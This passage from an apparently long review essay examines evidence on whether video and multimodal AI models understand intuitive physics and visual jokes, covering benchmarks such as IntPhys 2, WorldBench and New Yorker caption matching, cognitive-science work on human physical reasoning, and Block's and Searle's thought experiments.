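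These results are good evidence that a network can learn some intuitive physics from video without anyone building it in, but they are uneven across physical properties. On the GRASP benchmark, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether one object supports another, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It had no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are too rare in the training videos.

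The comparison with multimodal models is also uneven, because those models had to say in words which video was impossible, while V-JEPA didn't have to answer anything. Garrido and colleagues note that the scores don't show that language models can't acquire intuitive physics. For each model and property, they also reported the score from whichever length of past video worked best. Using one fixed length for all properties, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, which is about chance level. Other differences between the two set-ups may contribute to the drop from 66%, but a result that falls this far is not robust.

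### A harder test for video models

Meta's own researchers soon made the test harder. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,416 videos of realistic computer-generated scenes, often with a moving camera, in which something temporarily hides the important event. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick in the way, and the ball either bounces off it or passes straight through. The other two have no brick, and the ball either carries on or changes course for no reason. Each motion is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model can't score well by always rating the same motion as more plausible.

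Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best overall score on the main set. They then used the settings that produced it once on a held-out set whose answers they have not released.

| | What it predicts | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
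|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% | |
| V-JEPA 2 | video, as vectors | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | video, as vectors | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | text | 53.8% | 53.2% | |
| VideoMAEv2 | video, as pixels | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | video, for generation | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |

V-JEPA fell from near perfect to near chance. The best model, its successor V-JEPA 2, closed only about 16% of the gap between chance and the human score. Bordes and colleagues think memory is a large part of the problem, because objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. That would be a limit on how much video the models can handle at once, and would not by itself show that they misunderstand physics. The multimodal models in the table are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

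More video has not helped much so far. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children, about as close as anyone has come to LeCun's picture of a baby watching the world. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same set-up, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on more than 1.7 million hours of video, and a model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner may need data about its own movements as well as visual data. They add that real children see far more than 472 hours.

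Newer work has changed the scores only slightly. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, trained on millions of short clips, that scored 56.3%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations. Probes can detect a property even if the model doesn't use it, but they scored only about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 across several video generators and encoders.

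Researchers have questioned the surprise measure itself. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In some videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. So its "surprise" was lower when the ball passed through the solid platform than when the ball landed on it. An error threshold chosen on separate scenes wrongly labelled about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

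A rule such as "falling things keep falling" would produce the same pattern. In a set of four videos, that rule gets one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. Stopping may simply be harder to predict than falling, and one such rule couldn't explain V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys, which also uses sets of four. But the result suggests that the heuristics argument applies to video models as much as to language models, and that a network can train on videos of moving objects without learning what stops them.

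V-JEPA's predictions are still useful. *PhysForce* (2026) cites studies in which developers used V-JEPA's error as a training signal for video generators. This made the videos more physically plausible, both to human viewers and on a benchmark, and improved them more than signals from multimodal models did. That is some evidence for LeCun's view, since the model trained on video was better at evaluating motion. On the evidence so far, though, models trained on video have matched people only on simple scenes, and on IntPhys 2 the gap is still close to 40 percentage points.

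### Videos with the wrong gravity

Video generators show what a model predicts more directly, because researchers can measure the motion in the videos they produce. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each generator either several frames or a single image from the start of a video and had it continue the video. One part of the benchmark uses 469 videos of balls, blocks and dominoes to test concepts such as support and whether hidden objects continue to exist. The score is the area where objects in the generated and original videos overlap, divided by the total area they cover between them, so a perfect match scores 1. The best generator averaged 0.45 on simulated scenes and 0.41 on real ones.

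The other part measures physical constants. The researchers filmed objects falling in front of a checkerboard, which let them convert pixels into metres, and fitted a curve to the motion to find the acceleration. On real footage, this method gave 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true 9.81. In continuations generated by NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5, the acceleration averaged 4.8 for objects dropped in real scenes and 10.5 in simulated ones, with a wide spread in both. At 4.8, a ball takes 0.65 seconds to fall one metre instead of 0.45. Generators that started from a single image generally did worse, and in simulated drops CogVideoX's objects drifted slightly upwards on average.

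The paths usually had the right shape, straight down or a parabola, even when the acceleration was wrong. Most generators correctly gave rubber more friction than plastic, but they barely distinguished honey from thinner liquids. They were good at showing a ball roll down a ramp but worse at showing what happens when it hits a block at the bottom. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on heuristics, and Upadhyay and colleagues attribute it to reliance on what is common in the training videos.

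WorldBench has no human baseline for these predictions. Its 50 participants rated generated videos, and their ratings of motion agreed well with the overlap score ($r = 0.85$). Most people couldn't draw a ball falling with the right acceleration either, so a generator could fail this part of the test and still have decent intuitive physics. Because WorldBench tests models that produce pixels, an approach LeCun rejects, its results bear much more on whether video is enough than on whether his own approach will work.

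### How much text and still pictures contain

LeCun claims that a model must learn from something like video to understand physics. Low scores for video models don't refute him, because those models can fail for other reasons. Refuting him would take models that have learned physics mostly from text and still pictures.

People who disagree with LeCun can point out that photographs and text are full of information about motion. A photograph of a glass in mid-air above a wet floor shows a moment in a fall, and people constantly write about what they did to things and what happened next. On the held-out part of IntPhys 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which learned mainly from text, came within a percentage point of V-JEPA 2. Both scores are poor, but on LeCun's view V-JEPA 2 should have been well ahead. Shang and colleagues used the same information when they built PhiZero. For the part that predicts what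 happens next, they started with an ordinary multimodal model, chosen for its common-sense knowledge. They then trained it on video, because they found natural language too coarse to describe motion precisely.

This coarseness matters for liquids. In *Beyond Static Vision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave multimodal models five frames of a moving fluid and asked them to pick the next one from four options. The models scored between about 18% and 40%, while guessing would score 25%. The models also had to say whether a sequence contained a frame that didn't belong. Reasoning in text before answering raised GLM-4.1V's score on this task from 54% to 79%, but its score on picking the next frame rose only from 25% to 37%. Training on data from a physics simulator raised scores on the fluid tasks by up to 20.7 percentage points, which supports LeCun's view that models benefit from learning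 about motion directly.

Text seems to help more with whether a sequence of events makes sense than with exactly how a liquid moves. It can help answer what happens when the balloon strings are cut, because that question only asks for an outcome, and text describes outcomes well. A robot that pours milk needs to predict the exact movement.

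## What would count as physical understanding

A model can correctly say that balloons in a picture will fly away and still be very bad at predicting how fast. Whether it understands physics depends on what "understanding" requires, and people on both sides of the dispute have often set different requirements. A third position is that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, so a system can have one kind and lack another.

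### Degrees and kinds

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) make the best-known case for this position in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They were writing about models that took only text. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that such a model could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding rests on concepts, meaning mental models of things and events that include what causes what. People build these models from little data and use them to predict, to explain and to work out what would have happened under different conditions. In one of their examples, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles that moved on other circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Ptolemy's system predicted fairly well,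 but an astronomer couldn't use it to work out what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy, because it doesn't include the Sun's mass.

They also describe how a good score can mislead. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. But researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the answers. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to about what guessing would achieve.

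Even so, Mitchell and Krakauer leave open the possibility that statistics could amount to understanding. They ask whether it would still make sense to call a large system of correlations a set of shortcuts if it might do everything human concepts do. They also suggest that AI may already have produced "new modes of understanding", better than human understanding for problems with a lot of recorded knowledge and worse for problems with little data and clear causes.

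*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework in which the standard for understanding depends on the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations a system has to give. A system might understand seesaws well enough to predict which end goes down, but not how quickly. This graded view seems right, but people could use it to defend any claim of understanding by lowering the standard, so it is only useful if it comes with standards that a system can fail.

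### Four standards and a seesaw

Four standards cover most of what people in this dispute seem to want:

1. Reliable prediction: in new scenes from a stated range, the system is right at some stated rate, including in scenes where the usual heuristics fail.
2. What-if structure: something inside the system stands for each deciding quantity, meaning a physical quantity whose value settles the outcome. Changing that internal value changes the prediction in the way physics requires.
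3. Human method: the system reaches its predictions by the same kind of process as people, so it tends to find the same scenes hard and make the same mistakes.
4. Embodied concepts: whatever the system has in place of a concept such as "heavy" is connected to sensing and moving things, and not only to words.

Mitchell and Krakauer report one argument for requiring embodied concepts, which is that a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* describes a strong version of the idea, in which having a concept consists in rerunning the processes of perception and action. On that view, understanding "heavy" partly means rerunning what happens when you lift something.

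To see how the standards come apart, imagine a photograph of a seesaw with a 0.3-kilogram bucket at one end, 1 metre from the pivot. On the other side, half a metre from the pivot, a 2-kilogram brick holds that end down. Somebody is about to drop a ball into the bucket. A seesaw balances when weight times distance is equal on both sides, so once a ball of mass $m$ kilograms has settled, the bucket end goes down if

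$$(m + 0.3) \times 1.0 > 2 \times 0.5,$$

which means if the ball weighs more than 0.7 kilograms. A steel ball 6 centimetres across weighs about 0.9 kilograms and tips the seesaw. A tennis ball is slightly bigger but weighs less than 0.06 kilograms, so the bucket stays up.

A system that answers "the bucket goes down" whenever a ball lands in a bucket gets the steel ball right but the tennis ball wrong, so it fails at reliable prediction. A system trained on many photographs of seesaws might get both right without anything inside it that stands for weight. To test for what-if structure, researchers would look for an internal value that stands for the brick's distance from the pivot and change it from 50 centimetres to 16. That change lowers the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.32, so the prediction for the tennis ball should flip.

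A physics program a few lines long passes this test. It also predicts reliably if someone enters the measurements. But it doesn't use the human method, since it never makes the mistakes people make about balances, and it has no experience of lifting things.

A child who has spent all summer on seesaws may have embodied concepts and use a human method, but still not predict reliably. If the child considers only which side is heavier, they will expect the side with the 2-kilogram brick to go down, since the steel ball and bucket on the other side weigh 1.2 kilograms together. That prediction is wrong because the brick is closer to the pivot.

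A model that only answers questions about photographs fails the demand for embodied concepts by definition. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) tested whether acting on objects would improve such a model's predictions. Some multimodal models learned to build block towers by trial and error, while others learned from examples of the best moves. Both groups became almost perfect at the tasks they had trained on, but neither reliably succeeded at new physical tasks. This shows that some practice at acting isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the embodied view, because stacking simulated blocks is a very limited kind of experience.

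### A machine that stores every answer

Reliable prediction is only a kind of behaviour, and behaviour might not be enough for understanding. To show why, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its builders write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one of the speakers comes across as a sensible person. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass for a person for an hour, but it would only be looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

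The machine could also answer any question about the seesaw, including "what if somebody moved the brick?", because its stored conversations would include such questions. So the definition of what-if structure has to refer to the inside of the system. In Block's machine, nothing stands for the brick's distance, so researchers would have nothing to change from 50 to 16.

The usual reply is that no physical system could store so many answers. Suppose an hour's conversation runs to 2,400 words, with only two sensible choices for each word. That gives $2^{2400}$ conversations, or about $10^{722}$, while the observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who was writing about what could exist in principle. But any real system that can talk sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

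How much this reply helps depends on how broad the test is. The seesaw has five quantities: the weights of the ball, bucket and brick, and two distances. With 100 possible values for each, there are $10^{10}$ possible seesaws. A table that stores one bit per seesaw, for "up" or "down", takes 1.25 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. For scenes with ten objects and five quantities per object, there are $10^{100}$ cases, and no table could hold them. So something like Block's machine could get a high score on a narrow test but not across many kinds of scene, though a high score there could still come from heuristics.

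*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, a thorough enough test of behaviour could settle the question without an examination of those processes.

### How people predict what will fall

To apply the human-method standard, we need to know what people do, and psychologists disagree about that. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. A person looking at a tower of blocks has only a rough idea of where each block is. According to the theory, the mind therefore starts from several slightly different versions $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of the tower, plays each one forward in short time steps, and averages the results:

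$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(s_k),$$

where $F(s_k)$ is the share of blocks that fall in run $k$, and $J$ is the person's judgement of how unstable the tower is.

In their main experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. They were correct about 66% of the time. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the predictions of a computer simulation of this kind, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.64 with what would really have happened. One tower looked precarious but was delicately balanced. Almost any slightly shifted copy of it would collapse, so the noisy simulation predicted a fall, and people rated the tower among the least stable.

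Nearly the same simulation could predict quite different judgements. For 89% of towers, it predicted a direction of fall within 45 degrees of the one people expected. It also predicted whether people thought more red or more yellow blocks would fall off a table when somebody bumped it. In another experiment, some blocks weighed ten times as much as others, and people could tell which only by their colour. The simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings when it took the weights into account, and 0.63 when it ignored them. So people's predictions depended on weight, a quantity that helps decide what happens. Formulas based only on the tower's shape, such as its height, did worse in every experiment.

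Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement used only three to seven simulated runs. So few runs would make it hard to tell a tower with a 60% chance of falling from one with a 70% chance. They also found signs that people fall back on heuristics when a simulation would need too much time and precision.

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2015) argue that people reason about the physical world mostly with heuristics and other kinds of reasoning rather than simulation. If you put some things in a box, close the lid and shake it hard, it is very difficult to simulate all the collisions, but you know the things are still inside because objects in a closed container stay there. Similarly, people can be sure that an eel will stay in a closed tank without knowing how eels swim.

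Davis and Marcus also list mistakes that are hard to explain if people simulate physics accurately and err only because their perception is imprecise. People often misjudge balance beams, which obey the same laws as block towers and can even be part of one. When people have to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after somebody cuts the string, many of their drawings aren't even roughly right, but they do much better if they have to place a bucket to catch it. Physical experience doesn't always prevent mistakes either. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver who had carried lead weight belts for years, once slipped off a boat with three people's belts and was surprised to sink.

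These examples are strong evidence that people don't always simulate, but only weak evidence that they never do. One study that Davis and Marcus discuss suggests that people switch between simulation and other methods. People watched a ball bouncing around a table and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation fitted most of their guesses, but when the ball had to pass one target to get to the other, people found the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted.

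### Mistakes a simulation shouldn't make

Davis then looked for more direct evidence with Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and other colleagues. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019), they showed 100 people a ten-block tower and four heaps, and asked which heap the tower would collapse into. Three of the heaps were impossible because they had missing or extra blocks, or blocks of the wrong colour or shape. Anyone who had simulated the collapse should have ended up with the right ten blocks. People chose correctly 45% of the time, against 25% for guessing, even though the tower stayed on the screen. Even when each wrong heap was three blocks short, they were right only 69% of the time.

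In another experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of clips in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate sets of ramps, and predicted which ball would reach the ground first. They were right 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers had designed the clips so that the eventual loser seemed to be ahead, so the result doesn't measure how well people predict motion in everyday life. But a simulation that moves both balls forward together shouldn't pick the wrong ball so consistently.

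The most surprising mistake involves probabilities. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people clips of a pink ball dropping towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. On average, people put the chance that the pink ball would end up on the grass at 37%. When they saw the same scene again, they put the chance that the cannonball would hit the pink ball *and* the pink ball would end up on the grass at 45%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first can happen. Somebody who estimated the chances by counting simulated runs wouldn't make this mistake systematically. The researchers found the effect again with 180 people and three different wordings, and in three new kinds of scene.

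Supporters of the simulation theory have a good reply. In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant, and report that a model based on this idea fits the mistakes very well. For example, somebody judging the pink ball alone might leave out the cannonball, and so imagine the pink ball dropping into the hole. If the question mentions the cannonball, they include it in the simulation, where it can knock the pink ball onto the grass. This defends the simulation theory, but only by adding a shortcut for deciding what to leave out.

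It therefore seems likely that people use both simulation and heuristics. When Ludwin-Peery and colleagues asked people how they had matched towers to heaps, 50 described rules or heuristics, 19 described something like simulation, and 20 described both. People aren't always right about how they think, so I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers alone. But *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also points to heuristics, on the grounds that simulation can't fully explain what people do in some demanding or unfamiliar situations.

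If so, "genuine" understanding of physics can't mean understanding without heuristics, because people wouldn't have it either. How widely a heuristic applies matters more. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that reasoning from rules could be about as general as simulation if the rules describe how things behave across many kinds of scene. It also matters whether a system has a better method to use when a heuristic fails, as people sometimes do. In another study that Davis and Marcus describe, people were shown a narrow glass and a wide one, equally tall and equally full, and had to say which must tilt further before it pours. The answer is the narrow one. Of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got it wrong, but people who imagined tilting them did much better.

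### The same score with different mistakes

A model could match people's accuracy on a test and still get different questions wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* using Physion, a benchmark of computer-generated videos where the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each of the 1,200 test videos. The researchers compared these judgments with the answers of three networks that turn images or video into vectors, including Meta's V-JEPA 2. The networks don't answer in text, so the researchers trained probes to predict contact from the networks' activations, eight times per network with different random starting points.

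V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. But the majority verdict of the eight V-JEPA 2 probes differed from the people's on 26.4% of the videos. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves' verdicts differed on only 4.8%.

The contrast is a bit less dramatic than it looks. Each half contains about 50 people, so individual quirks mostly cancel out. And if V-JEPA 2 and people had made completely unrelated mistakes at these rates, they would have disagreed on about

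$$0.732 \times 0.258 + 0.268 \times 0.742 \approx 39\%$$

of the videos. They do share some mistakes, then, but far fewer than two groups of people share with each other.

V-JEPA 2 did better than people in scenes with linked objects (76% against 64%) and worse in scenes with dominoes (58% against 69%). V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed 10.5% of the time in the few videos where the objects were already touching in the last visible frame, which left nothing to predict, and 26.8% of the time in the rest. Li and colleagues think these results fit a system that relies more on regularities in what is visible than on simulating what comes next. They add that the networks might contain something like a simulation that the probes did not detect.

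There is less evidence about multimodal models that answer in text. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* cites earlier work in which such models didn't match human behaviour well on visual tasks that included intuitive physics. Claims that a model has reached "human level" also depend on how researchers test the humans. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people general questions about pictures and found that viewing conditions changed their accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, so a one-point gap on Physion means very little.

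Testing whether a system uses the human method is useful for modeling the human mind or guessing where the system will go wrong, but it is a poor test of whether the system understands physics. The physics program doesn't work out the seesaw the way people do, and its answers are better as a result. Better tests for a multimodal model are whether it predicts reliably and whether it has what-if structure, meaning that its answer changes when a tennis ball replaces the steel one and that something inside it represents the weight.

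## What explaining a visual joke shows

The best-documented question from GPT-4's launch was about why a picture was funny, not what would happen next. Answering it well might still require knowing how physical things behave, because many visual jokes show something that couldn't happen. But many others depend only on customs and words, so a correct explanation is evidence that a model understands physics only if the joke can't be explained without physics.

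### Mismatch and resolution

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) lists three families of theories about humour. People may laugh because they feel superior to somebody, because a joke frees them from some constraint, or because they notice an incongruity, which is a clash between things that don't normally go together. Research on AI and cartoons often uses a two-step version of the incongruity account, in which the viewer notices the mismatch and then finds a way of looking at the scene that makes sense of it.

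In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) give the example of a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat. The man next to it complains, "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The mismatch is that amoebas are microscopic and don't take flights. The resolution is that the man treats this one as an ordinary passenger who takes up too much room. Someone who only pointed out that amoebas are small would miss the joke.

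Some older evidence suggests that oddness alone isn't enough to make a scene funny. *We Are Humor Beings* (2015) describes a model that learned to predict how funny people would find simple drawn scenes. The model did better than a strong baseline that only detected anomalies.

### Taking the adapter joke apart

GPT-4's explanation of the phone adapter mentions size, which is why the joke can look like evidence about physics. But most of the steps to that explanation need no physics:

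| Step | What a viewer has to know | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the plug and the port | A blue plug with 15 pins is a VGA connector | Names of things |
| Know what they are for | VGA plugs go with monitors, and Lightning plugs with iPhones | What goes with what |
| Know their sizes | A VGA plug is much bigger than a phone's charging port | Physical, but common in writing |
| Notice the mismatch | VGA plugs don't go with phones | What goes with what, though a judgement that the plug can't fit would also do |
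| Say why it is absurd | The plug is old and large, and the phone is new and small | Convention for age, physical knowledge for size |

Judging whether a plug fits a port means comparing their dimensions. The metal shell of a VGA plug is about 17 millimetres wide and 8 high, while a Lightning plug is about 7 by 1.5. Many iPhones are only about 8 millimetres thick, so no port in their edge could take a VGA plug. GPT-4's explanation included none of this, and the joke can be explained without it. People often write that VGA plugs are bulky and old, and a model could have picked up both adjectives from such text without comparing the size of a plug with that of a port.

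The most revealing detail in the GPT-4 answer that OpenAI published is the small Lightning connector on the end of the plug. It shows that the product is a Lightning cable made to look like a VGA cable, and that the small end fits the phone. This resolves the mismatch by explaining how the first panel is possible. But GPT-4's explanation of the joke omitted the small connector and described plugging the large one into the port, which nobody in the picture is doing.

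This doesn't show that GPT-4 had no idea of the sizes. People also speak loosely when they explain jokes, and they laugh at this one because a VGA plug appears to be in a phone. But a viewer keeping track of what fits into what would probably have mentioned the Lightning end. A follow-up question, such as whether the phone would charge with that end cut off, would have tested this much better, but OpenAI published none. The picture had also been on Reddit, so GPT-4 may have learned from other people's comments on it.

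### Matching captions to cartoons

Hessel and colleagues made the first large test of this kind from The New Yorker's caption contest. Every week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in suggestions, and the editors pick three finalists. The researchers collected 704 cartoons from 14 years of contests and set three tasks:

- Matching: pick the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options. The other four were finalists for different cartoons, so a model can't succeed by picking the only funny one.
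- Ranking: tell a finalist from a less successful entry for the same cartoon.
- Explanation: say in a few sentences why the winning combination is funny.

In one cartoon, people are drinking from enormous mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To match the caption to the cartoon, a model has to connect the big mugs with a lot of milk, and a lot of milk with a cow. This requires little physics beyond knowing that a bigger mug holds more milk.

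The best model that worked from the pictures was a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together. After extra training on the cartoons, it matched 62% of them correctly, compared with an average of 94% for three people.

The study also tested GPT-4, but gave it descriptions written by people instead of the cartoons themselves. These descriptions included what was unusual about each scene, so GPT-4 didn't have to find the mismatch itself. With this help, it got 84.5% of the matching task right. For the explanation task, three crowdworkers compared GPT-4's explanation with one by a member of the research team. The majority preferred the human explanation for 88 of the 130 cartoons (67.7%). GPT-4 still beat its predecessor, GPT-3, in 93% of comparisons.

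When all three crowdworkers preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually got the scene wrong. In one cartoon, two cave dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one of them says he isn't a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 interpreted this as a remark about the hole. In another, something launches a barber's customer, but GPT-4's explanation suggested that the barber took off. Only the barber mistake has much to do with physics, because it concerns what moved, whereas the cave mistake concerns what a remark refers to.

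### Comics and newer models

In *Humor in Pixels*, Ryan, Tan and colleagues (2025) went beyond single cartoons and tested six multimodal models on 2,800 comics, most with several panels, from seven sources including *Peanuts* and *xkcd*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were the strongest overall.

Every model scored about 0.98 out of 1 for recognising that a comic was meant to be funny, but a program that always answered "funny" would do about as well, because only 33 of the 2,800 comics were not meant to be funny. The models did much worse when they had to put shuffled panel numbers into reading order. Gemini got 65% of the comics right and GPT-4o 61%, and a common mistake was to read from left to right regardless of the numbers.

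Ryan and colleagues also asked people to choose the best of seven explanations for each of 70 comics. One explanation came from a person and six from models. The human explanation won 48 times and GPT-4o's won 14 times. If all seven had been equally good, each would have won about 10 times. In a separate test, GPT-4o's explanations were usually relevant, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7. But the models often made general remarks about absurdity or surprise that missed the point of the comic. GPT-4's explanation of the adapter does this to some extent.

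More recent studies have returned to the New Yorker cartoons. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, tested GPT-4o and ten models with downloadable weights, while Vural and colleagues tested models that included OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The matching scores now look like this:

| | What they worked from | Correct | Reported by |
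|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 20% | |
| CLIP, with extra training | picture | 62% | Hessel and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | written description | 85% | Hessel and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | picture | 82% | Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B, best of the downloadable models | picture | 62% | Liang and colleagues |
| o3 | picture | 83% | Vural and colleagues |
| Three people, two of them authors of the study | picture | 94% | Hessel and colleagues |
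| Non-experts | picture | 53% | Vural and colleagues |
| One expert in the contest | picture | 100% | Vural and colleagues |

The human scores vary more than the scores of the best models. The model o3 scores 11 points below the people in the original study but 30 points above the non-experts that Vural and colleagues recruited. The expert may well have remembered some of the captions, and two of the three people in the original study had helped write that study. So it isn't clear that the best models still trail ordinary readers on this task, and o3 and GPT-4o are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

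The models may also have been helped by training on the magazine's cartoons or captions. Vural and colleagues point out that OpenAI has a partnership with the magazine's publisher to display its content, although this doesn't mean that OpenAI trained o3 on the captions. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has produced images suspiciously similar to cartoons the magazine had published. This is only weak evidence of contamination, because it concerns the pictures ChatGPT makes, not the ones it explains.

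A stronger reason for caution is that models can explain these cartoons without seeing them. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of about 300 cartoons and asked them to explain the captions. Another model checked whether each explanation contained the points the researchers considered essential. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of those points. The checker was somewhat lenient, so the true figure is probably lower, but a good description is clearly often enough for a model to explain the joke.

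Another result from the same study supports the view that these answers draw on more than stock associations. Two models explained cartoons better after training in reasoning about only mathematics, science or programming, which presumably taught them nothing about politicians or sharks. The researchers think that working out a joke means trying one reading, dropping it and trying another, as in solving a problem. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues found that the "thinking" version of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, matched 46% of the New Yorker captions correctly, compared with 51% for the ordinary version.

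Liang and colleagues also report scores on manga (Japanese comics) that come closer to measuring prediction. GPT-4o recognised backgrounds 98% of the time and located panels 99% of the time, but answered only 64% of questions about the next panel correctly. The next panel can depend on the plot as much as on physics, so this is only weak evidence about whether the model can predict how objects fall and collide.

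### The Visual Room

All these scores measure how often a model is right. Some philosophers think that no score could show that a program understands anything. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends out sensible replies, so people outside conclude that he knows the language. Searle argued that a computer, too, only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

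*Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the notes with pictures. The operator in this room has manuals for describing shapes, colours, objects and facial expressions, and an instruction book for turning the results into a description or a verdict such as "this is sarcasm". The operator can give correct verdicts without knowing what any of the pictures mean.

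Philosophers have made several replies to Searle, and most of them apply here too:

- The systems reply is that the operator is only one part, and that the whole system of operator, rulebook and notes might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not know Chinese.
- The robot reply is that the symbols would have meaning if cameras and arms connected the room to the world. Searle answered that a camera would only send in more symbols. The Visual Room is very close to this answer.
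- The brain simulator reply supposes that the rules copy every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. It would then seem odd to say that the speaker understands and the copy doesn't. Searle answered that a simulation of a brain needn't have the brain's powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.
- The other minds reply is that we judge whether other people understand by what they do, so we should judge machines in the same way. Searle answered that the question is what we credit people with, not how we find out that they have it.

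Researchers can investigate whether a model represents physics without settling this debate. Even if the operator understands nothing, the rulebook could still support what-if questions, for instance through an entry for the weight of a ball.

Zhang and colleagues also turned their argument into a test with two stages. A model first describes a picture, and software compares its description with one by a person. If they are similar enough, the model has passed the perception stage. The researchers then look only at the pictures it passed and count how often it misjudges what they mean:

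$$\text{gap} = P(\text{wrong interpretation} \mid \text{correct description}).$$

They applied this to 924 pictures with text from Reddit, about half of them sarcastic. The gap averaged 17.1%, and was between about 10% and 13% for GPT-4V, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried 100 posts, half of them humorous. Of the posts each model described well enough, GPT-4V misjudged 10 of 85 (11.8%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet misjudged 9 of 74 (12.2%).

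Separating the stages is useful because it distinguishes a model that misses a joke from one that misreads the drawing. But these figures don't support the Visual Room argument. The operator in the thought experiment could give the right verdict every time and still understand nothing, so the size of the gap, here 12%, can neither confirm nor refute the argument. People also misjudge sarcasm, and the researchers report no human score for comparison. The sarcastic and ordinary posts came from different Reddit communities, so a model may have been able to get some answers right from the topic alone.

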